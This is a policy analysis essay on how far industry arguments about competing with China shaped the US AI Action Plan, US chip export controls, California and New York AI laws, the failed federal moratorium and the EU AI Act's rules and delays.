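Ball also said that he had done most of the research for the plan before joining the White House. By late April, the text was about 75 percent similar to the final version. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast recorded on his last day in the job, Ball dated the first complete draft to the end of April or early May. He therefore had only a few weeks to use the comments before most of the plan took shape, although his colleagues could have started reading them earlier. Ball added that the White House had turned down many "great ideas" from the comments to keep the plan short and focused.

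Officials did much of the remaining work among themselves. From late April to July, Ball sent agencies the recommendations that concerned them and revised the text with them. Agencies sometimes questioned whether a proposal was a good idea, or whether they had the staff and money to carry it out. White House offices received the whole plan about a month before its release. A company could have influenced the plan by persuading one of these agencies to change a recommendation, without this appearing in the public comments.

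Ball's account is valuable because he decided between conflicting suggestions. But he might overestimate how much came from his own earlier work, he had good reason to be polite about the public's contributions, and he declined to describe other officials' private views. Still, his account and the dates make it possible to judge some of the matches.

The best evidence of influence concerns electricity. Ball read the advice before or while he was writing, found it useful and remembered it months later. But the administration already wanted faster construction, so the comments are more likely to have improved the proposals than to have put the subject in the plan. Influence on testing and exports is less certain. The submissions reached the White House in time and the administration adopted similar policies, but no public record connects the two. Kratsios also traced the plan back to 2018,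 telling senators in *AI've Got a Plan* (Kratsios, 2025) that it furthered "first steps" towards AI dominance that Trump had taken that year.

On state laws, Ball's own views may have mattered more than the companies' requests. In the podcast, he said he had told a reporter around December 2024, before taking the job, that a moratorium on state AI laws would be bad policy and would not work politically. He also thought it would be "complete insanity" to give companies preemption and protection from liability merely for publishing information about their models and safety measures. He did not mention OpenAI, but its proposal to exempt companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government offered a similar exchange. The plan's more limited approach to state laws fits Ball's position better than OpenAI's.

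The submissions also probably did not persuade officials to see AI as a race. Ball said that politicians would eventually need to offer the public something better than "China, China, China", and that both parties relied on that argument because they could not agree on anything else. If he is right, officials had their own reason to talk about China, whatever companies wrote in their submissions.

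## Did the argument change US export rules and the fight over state AI laws?

The AI Action Plan could only make recommendations, but export rules and state laws bind companies. Companies warned that strict rules in either area would help China. The Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, as Nvidia and Oracle wanted. The rule's supporters had also used the competitiveness argument, saying it would keep America ahead. Seven weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws. Claims about the race with China probably mattered less than diplomacy and access to the president in chip policy, and less than child safety and states' rights in the Senate.

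### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office. It divided countries into three groups, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained cut off. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were in a middle group.

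Each company in the middle group could receive about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country also had a cap of 50,000 for 2025 to 2027, which its government could double by signing an agreement with Washington.

Large cloud companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards. Even then, they could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power in the middle group, and no more than 7 percent in any one of its countries, such as India. A company would therefore have needed sites in at least four of these countries to use its full allowance.

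The rule also restricted where companies could store the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. Biden's officials wanted to keep the largest data centres in America and allied countries while letting most ordinary sales continue.

### Would the limits help America or China?

Oracle, which sells cloud computing, attacked a draft of the rule in December 2024. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, wrote that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI systems to China. A second article, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. Glueck accepted controls on frontier models and on AI that helps design weapons of mass destruction, but argued that most cloud customers use chips for harmless purposes such as detecting fraud.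 The 80 percent figure is hard to reconcile with a rule that let allies buy chips freely and let many other countries buy tens of thousands each.

Nvidia's Ned Finkle accused the Biden administration of undermining American leadership with a "regulatory morass", Fortune reported. Microsoft argued in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that countries in the rule's middle group would look elsewhere if they could not count on American supplies, making the rule a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector." The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American developers need users worldwide because they learn from how people use their models.

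Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, calling the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and asking the government to keep and strengthen it. Anthropic argued that without controls, AI data centres could move abroad, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had.

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether China could supply the customers that America turned away. Anthropic said that Huawei's newest chip delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's, and that only about 20 percent of the units of an earlier Huawei chip came off the production line without defects. A country that cannot make enough chips for its own developers is unlikely to take over the world market soon. Somala and Bye later estimated that Huawei's output was low, which supports Anthropic's argument. Opponents of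 the rule have a stronger case in the long run, because foreign buyers who cannot rely on American chips have a reason to invest in alternatives.

Anthropic's evidence that earlier controls had slowed China was weaker. It cited Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased the computing power they used for training fivefold a year, and Chinese laboratories only threefold. But the US first imposed its main controls on chip sales to China in 2022, so they could not have started the slowdown, though they might have prolonged it.

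Some outside experts wanted to fix the rule. The Carnegie article proposed adding more allies to the top group, dropping the 7 percent limit, and cutting the licence-free allowance to about 300 chips. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, also wanted the government to balance restrictions with efforts to promote American AI abroad. Officials who wanted America to stay ahead could therefore have kept, changed or dropped the rule.

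### Why did the Commerce Department withdraw the rule?

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, announced the withdrawal. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons. One is that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, which is close to what Nvidia and Oracle had argued. The other is that it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status."

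The agency told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig still called the withdrawal an "enforcement pause" in a note on the agency's May 2026 guidance.

The timing suggests that formal comments did little to cause the withdrawal. The Biden administration had issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered comments on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official record lists 67 comments and a closing date of May 16, three days after the withdrawal was announced. Anthropic sent its comment on April 29. By May 8, Carnegie had reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule. The companies' public attacks between December and February came early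 enough to matter, as did any private meetings.

The official reasons are too general to trace to a particular company. Many critics of regulation complain about lost innovation and extra burdens, and the announcement does not include Oracle's 80 percent figure or anything else as distinctive. The outcome also went further than OpenAI had asked, since OpenAI had accepted the three tiers.

The companies did not have to change many minds, because Trump's officials had inherited the rule from Biden, whose AI policies they had rejected since their first day in office. However, Carnegie reported that the administration had competing factions and had not made a final decision on what should replace the rule, so the companies could have strengthened the side that favoured exports.

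Diplomacy is the main rival explanation. India, Israel and other partners had complained about being left out of the top group. On the day of the announcement, Trump was in Saudi Arabia, starting a Gulf tour on which he and his hosts promoted plans for large data centres using American chips. The rule's caps would have complicated those plans. Diplomacy explains the official concern about second-tier countries and may help explain the date of the announcement. Warnings about China probably made the decision easier to justify, but they can't have been the only cause, because supporters of the rule gave officials similar warnings.

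### Selling chips to China

The administration changed its policy more clearly on sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 chip there without a licence, a step Anthropic praised. It reversed that decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. The following month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

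In December Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Huang had met Trump again a few days earlier. The policy had no obvious source in the Action Plan submissions, because no major technology company had dared to suggest in March that China should get leading American AI chips, according to Phenomenal World (2025).

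The Commerce Department put the decision into force with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously expected to refuse licences for such chips, but now they would consider each application. The change came with several conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- Exports could not delay American orders.
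- The buyer had to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory had to check the chips' performance.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the government appears to collect the 25 percent as a tariff. Chips made abroad enter the United States, incur the tariff and then go to China. The department said the rule was needed to secure the national security benefits of American AI leadership. It took no public comments before issuing the rule because the law exempts export rules from the comment requirement.

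The new rule matches Nvidia's interests more specifically than in the Diffusion Rule case, because it names the H200 as an example of a qualifying chip. The administration had also reversed its position, and Huang had spoken to Trump before both the July and December decisions. This is fairly good evidence that Nvidia influenced the policy, but not that its competitiveness argument did. Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the sales also gave the government revenue and helped in trade talks with Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets.

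Opponents of the sales got some of what they wanted. In late 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill, but the January rule's condition about American orders had a similar aim.

The government tightened its policy again in 2026. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, even if the buyer was in another country. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet. Oracle objected again in *How we win* (2026), where Glueck warned that the bill would put America on a path to second place in the AI race.

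On November 16 the department targeted the same problem with a new rule requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule was meant to stop Chinese developers from getting around the controls by using data centres there. Carnegie had predicted in 2025 that controlling one group of countries would move smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to other parts of Asia or Latin America. It had also predicted that officials might eventually return to something like the Diffusion Rule, and the new rule was a step in that direction.

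The November rule followed a scandal at Nvidia. According to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), Huang had resigned the week before, during a board investigation into claims about a relationship with a woman whom unnamed US officials accused of spying for China. Beijing called the spying allegations "entirely groundless". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Nvidia to explain who had overseen its compliance with export rules. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese experts who said that Washington had wanted tighter controls long before Huang resigned and was using the controversy as a pretext. The May guidance supports their first claim. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration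 over how to regulate chip sales abroad.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products to China in the third quarter of 2026 but then stopped shipping them, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. Policy had moved from a ban to sales and back towards restriction in about 19 months, while the official goal of American leadership stayed the same. That goal explains these changes less well than trade negotiations, the president's preference for deals, Huang's access to Trump and then the loss of Nvidia's most effective advocate.

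### California and New York

Companies also used the competitiveness argument against state laws, beginning with California's SB 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut down their models and pay for yearly outside audits. Besides warning about China, opponents predicted that the bill would harm California. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Anthropic, which had won several amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

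Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and expressed concern about curtailing innovation. His main objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models without considering how people used them, so it could miss dangerous smaller ones. He did not mention China. Newsom also had political reasons for caution, since Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. The companies' warnings about the state's economy may have contributed to the veto, but there is little sign that arguments about the race with China did.

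Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law by the same sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The table compares SB 1047 with the two laws as their governors approved them.

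| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed | Became law | Became law after changes |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

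If a developer had spent $500 million on computing power to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $50 million, 50 times the maximum under SB 53.

Industry pressure is one possible reason SB 53 was milder, but the law also has a well-documented source in the work of experts Newsom appointed after the veto. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed certain federal or European commitments. The final law includes a much narrower provision that lets the state accept a suitable federal standard for reporting incidents. OpenAI's request might have encouraged that provision, but legislators often try to avoid duplicate reports.

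In New York, the text changed more after lawmakers voted on it. The version they passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that state laws like this would help China win the race for AI leadership. Governor Kathy Hochul and lawmakers agreed to cut the fines by 90 percent, drop the ban and bring the law closer to California's.

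These changes fit the companies' complaint about differing state laws better than their warnings about China. New York copied much of California's approach, which reduced the cost of complying with both states' rules. If it had feared that regulation would help China, it could have abandoned the law. The changes weakened the law, but the companies had wanted no state law at all.

### The moratorium in Congress

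While New York's lawmakers were considering the RAISE Act, Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from enforcing such laws. In May 2025 a House committee added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed that month. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, because the special procedure for budget bills excludes measures that do not affect the budget. He and other supporters argued that differing state laws would make it harder for American companies to compete with China.

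OpenAI and Google had asked for federal preemption in March, early enough to have influenced the House proposal. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had suggested a "learning period" moratorium in 2024, and the House text was closer to his idea than to OpenAI's proposed exemption for companies that cooperated with the federal government. The companies may have added support for a moratorium, but they were probably not its only source.

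Many Republicans opposed the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their states' power to protect residents, and 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed it too. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about children's safety online and about musicians, whose voices a Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for both, but she withdrew her support a day later because she feared it would still let technology companies exploit children.

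On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin was wider than the actual opposition, because supporters of the moratorium, including Cruz, had nothing to gain by resisting once the compromise collapsed and voted for removal too. Still, the competitiveness argument had failed to win over enough Republicans, even though their party's leaders had promoted the moratorium. Opponents could accept that the US was in a race with China and still care more about protecting children or preserving the powers of the states.

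### The executive order and the bills of 2026

The administration held to its view after the defeat. Later that month, its AI Action Plan proposed limiting some funds for states with burdensome rules, and in the autumn Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that presented state regulation as an obstacle to winning the AI race. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

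An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges to strike state laws down. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety. This exception addressed one of the main objections that had defeated the moratorium, so the defeat appears to have influenced the administration's next proposal.

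The order gave companies a policy that Congress had refused them, but its origins resemble those of the Action Plan. Trump had already called for a single federal standard in July, and he and advisers such as Sacks didn't need a public consultation to pursue one. Companies with access to the White House may have encouraged them, but the administration's existing position is enough to explain the order.

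By mid-2026 supporters of preemption in Congress were offering federal regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

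Compared with the 2025 moratorium, the draft had a much shorter freeze, covered only state laws on AI development and placed new duties on leading companies. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, trade unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and an AI safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on those dangers before the November elections. The only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

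Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that evaluate models would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

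In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium. That is compatible with the position in the leaked draft, since the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal ones. The draft shows that a company can support regulation and still want preemption. If Congress later adopts the draft's test of imminent catastrophic risk, such a specific match would be fairly good evidence of Anthropic's influence.

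Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Transformer judged that AI had decided few races, but that groups campaigning for AI safety had done well and the industry's groups poorly. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but expects differing state laws to remain. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Preemption is therefore most likely to pass as part of a bargain that gives Democrats stricter rules for AI companies and the president a single national standard.

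## Did the argument change the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act is much broader than the state laws that companies fought in California and New York. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

From 2023, many companies warned that the Act would leave Europe behind the United States and China. The warning probably helped to lighten the rules for general-purpose models that year, after the French and German governments backed the companies. It also gave the European Commission a reason to reopen the Act in 2025. But the main result, a delay of the high-risk rules, might have happened anyway because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

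### The 2020 consultation and the 2021 proposal

In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper with options for regulating AI and accepted responses until June. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses these responses to compare what businesses and other groups wanted. Of the 1,216 responses, it excludes 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. Of the remaining 505, 201 came from companies and business associations, 109 from NGOs and consumer groups, 85 from academic institutions, and 110 from others, such as trade unions and public authorities.

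The questionnaire asked for ratings from 1 to 5, so the researchers did not have to interpret written text. They averaged each respondent's answers to six questions about concerns, such as whether AI might endanger safety or discriminate. They did the same for six questions about how important it was for the law to require safeguards such as human oversight and good training data. The table gives the average scores their statistical model predicts for each group.

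| Group | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted looser rules, but they still considered mandatory requirements important. Technology companies scored 4.06 on requirements and other businesses 4.22, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The gap between businesses and the other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. The predicted business score for requirements fell from 4.4 in the country with the weakest sector to 4.1 in the country with the strongest.

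These scores measure preferences, not arguments, and none of the 12 questions mentioned foreign rivals. Some written comments come closer to a competitiveness argument, though the two quoted here don't name a rival. DigitalEurope, a digital industry association, asked the Commission to "avoid burdensome requirements for companies serving markets across the world." CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation".

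When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, five of the six requirements in the questionnaire reappeared as duties for high-risk systems. Respondents can't take much credit for this, because the Commission had written the list before anyone answered.

The proposal's approach to enforcement was closer to what businesses wanted. Tallberg and colleagues found that businesses tended to favour self-regulation, while PICUM, a network that supports undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to check compliance. The Act relies heavily on developers to assess their own high-risk systems and requires an outside assessor only for biometric identification, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). But the Commission had modelled the Act on existing EU product safety laws, many of which let manufacturers check their own products, and that precedent could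 explain the choice even without lobbying.

The Commission then received about 300 responses to the published proposal, but it had already made its main choices. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter was the largest addition by the European Parliament and the national governments. Few respondents in 2021 could have foreseen it, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the following year.

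### General-purpose models in 2023

In June 2023 the Parliament voted for binding duties on all developers of foundation models, the large models that underlie products like ChatGPT. Executives of about 150 companies responded in an open letter that the draft "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of the letter's organisers. He was by then the main lobbyist for Mistral AI, a French developer founded that April. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that in office he had said "we need more regulation". Over the summer Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

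The Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the talks for the national governments, then backed a tiered approach with stricter rules for the most powerful models. On November 10 France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models, and the talks stalled. The three governments proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
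|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Binding law with fines | Codes of conduct, with no fines at first | Binding law with fines |
| Duties for all models | Reduce risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy; register the model | Publish a standard description of the model | Keep technical documentation; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of training data |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | None | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against hackers |

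*LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language models, describes the same two tiers in the final Act. A model is presumed to belong in the upper tier if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

Corporate Europe Observatory calls the deal a major victory for Big Tech, which is fair for most models, because their developers no longer had to assess risks to health or fundamental rights. But the three governments had wanted self-regulation and got a binding law instead. The organisation says OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in March 2024. The heaviest duties therefore fell on an American company, and the European startups escaped them at first. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

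The startups' access to their governments is well documented. Jonas Andrulis's German company Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate the uses of AI models and not the models themselves, and the German government adopted that position. In France, Stanislas Polu of the startup Dust had dinner with President Macron. Polu later wrote that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next, though founders may exaggerate their influence.

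The German position can't be attributed to Aleph Alpha alone, since the Commission's 2021 proposal had also regulated uses instead of models. German officials also had their own reasons to court the industry. In April 2023, before the Parliament's vote, an internal economy ministry memo recommended raising the ministry's profile in AI because of the media coverage. Negotiators were already discussing separate tiers before the three governments rejected binding rules, so the idea of sparing smaller models did not come from that refusal. The refusal may explain why the lower tier's duties ended up so light.

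Mistral and Aleph Alpha said that Europe needed its own AI companies to keep up with America and China, and their governments wanted such companies too. Those governments then opposed a specific part of the draft, and most of that part was removed. This is the clearest case in the Act's history of the competitiveness argument probably making a difference. But nobody can separate the effect of the argument from the effect of who made it, because ministers might have helped a promising national company whatever reason it gave.

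The argument looked weaker two months after the deal, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. The overlap does not prove that it did, but American companies had also been campaigning against rules for foundation models, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes. The lighter duties applied to their smaller models too, so a change that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had justified as help for European companies also helped their American rivals.

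### The code of practice

The deal left the new duties vague. For example, it required developers of powerful models to reduce systemic risks without saying how. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators chose a code of practice because formal technical standards would have taken too long. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

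Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to the law firm King & Spalding. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code on July 10, 2025. Two of the changes between the first draft and the final code favoured developers.

| Subject | First draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research | Four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
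| Training data obtained from other organisations | Developers check it for copyright problems | No such commitment |

The change to the list of risks is smaller than it looks, because developers must still consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The final code also kept independent outside evaluation of the most powerful models, with some exceptions, although some developers had objected.

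Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported during the drafting that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Developers had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants had fewer chances to speak to them. That access may well have mattered, but developers' main complaint was that the drafts went beyond the Act. This legal argument would have carried weight with the experts because they had no power to create new duties.

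Developers also had leverage apart from their arguments, because a voluntary code is of little use if the largest companies refuse to sign it. This gave the experts a reason to accommodate them. Meta refused anyway, saying the code would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's AI development.

The competitiveness argument did not get the companies a delay. Kroet (2025) reports in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that Google and others had asked for more time to comply with the code, and that a Commission spokesperson said officials were considering putting it into practice at the end of 2025. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, as planned. Under the Act, the Commission already had to wait a year to enforce them for new models and two years for existing ones.

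### From refusal to delay

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He linked Europe's slow growth largely to its weak technology sector and criticised overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. He did not ask for a delay of the AI Act, but his report helped make simpler regulation a central aim of the new Commission.

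The delay affected the high-risk rules, which were due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices a year later. Several steps towards the delay came before the best-known company request.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4, 2025 | A consultation on AI strategy closes; developers name missing standards and guidance as their main obstacle |
| June 5 | Poland raises a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers |
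| July 3 | More than 40 European company heads ask for a two-year pause |
| August 31 | European standards bodies miss their deadline |
| September 16 | The Commission opens a call for evidence on simplifying digital laws; Draghi says the high-risk rules should be paused |
| November 19 | The Commission proposes a delay |
| July 27, 2026 | The amended Act enters into force |

In their letter, the company heads, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, based their case for a pause on competitiveness. They said that unclear and overlapping rules would discourage investment and slow innovation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025). They warned that the law could stop Europe from keeping pace with China and the United States. They wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and wrote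 that it would show Europe was serious about its "simplification and competitiveness agenda".

The letter's signatories were joining a discussion that had already begun. They welcomed "recent discussions considering the need to postpone the enforcement of the AI Act", in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that the Czech Republic had called for a delay of at least two years. In June the Commission had said it was open to a pause if the tools companies needed to comply were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). The letter added the support of large European manufacturers. Until then, the loudest opponents of the Act had mostly been American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act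 implementation*.

Within days the Commission refused to pause the deadlines. Four and a half months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and to products 12 months after. If the tools were still not ready, the rules would apply anyway from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for products.

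The Parliament and the national governments dropped the flexible start and kept the two final dates. The table compares some of the industry's requests with the proposal and the law.

| Request | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules by two years (company heads) | Up to 16 months for stand-alone systems, up to 12 for products | 16 and 12 months |
| Pause the duties on general-purpose models (company heads) | No | No |
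| Allow use of sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems (Google, the trade group ITI) | Yes, where necessary | Yes, where strictly necessary |
| Reduce overlap with other rules on machinery (manufacturers) | No exemption for machinery | Act no longer applies directly to machinery |

The legislators also went against the omnibus's general direction by adding a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

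### Which submissions did the Commission use?

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, reports that 63 percent of the 512 responses to the call for evidence came from companies and business associations, 9 percent from NGOs and 2 percent from trade unions. The call closed 36 days before the Commission published the proposal, so officials had little time to develop new ideas from it.

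The document's chapter on AI and its summary of the responses describe views by type of respondent and do not name any individual submission. Nobody can therefore use them to trace a particular company's influence. They do show what officials had been told about the delay:

- Most businesses wanted a later start, but disagreed about its form. Some wanted a year without fines, others a postponement until 6 to 24 months after standards were ready, and others different dates for different industries.
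- Almost all the NGOs that responded, especially consumer groups, opposed a delay. They argued that it would discourage companies from investing in compliance.
- Many small companies asked for guidance, subsidies and simpler procedures, and did not necessarily want the law to change.

Respondents of all types asked the Commission not to overhaul the Act. The Commission's proposal was closer to the position of large businesses on timing, but it was limited in scope, as most respondents wanted. Several large, mostly foreign companies had asked for a higher computing threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models, but the proposal did not raise it.

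In *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compare quotations from individual lobbying papers with the proposed amendments. DigitalEurope had asked for the high-risk rules to take effect at least 12 months after the standards came out, which resembles the Commission's flexible start. Dot Europe, another association with Big Tech members, had asked the Commission to stop requiring registration of systems whose developers consider them exempt from the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed removing that requirement.

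The match on registration is specific enough to suggest that officials might have used the submission. The match on timing is weaker evidence, because the Commission had already linked a possible pause to missing tools in June, months before DigitalEurope replied to the call for evidence. The two organisations also concentrate on requests that the Commission granted. For example, they quote Meta's demand to pause the whole Act but count the partial delay as a success for the industry. A full measure of preference attainment would also have to count the requests that the Commission refused.

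Competitiveness was not the only reason companies gave for their requests. Meta warned that the EU might fall "behind in the global AI race", but Google justified the wider use of sensitive data by saying that it would help developers prevent discrimination. If Google persuaded anyone with that submission, it did so without appealing to competitiveness. The registration change was also too small to affect Europe's position against any rival, since the Commission expected it to save companies less than €150,000 a year in total.

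### Late standards, governments and American pressure

The Commission attributed the delay mainly to practical problems. In 2023 it had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, and they did not finish by August 31, 2025. Many member states had also missed an August deadline to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The second recital of the adopted text also cites "the delayed preparation of standards" (Council of the EU, 2026).

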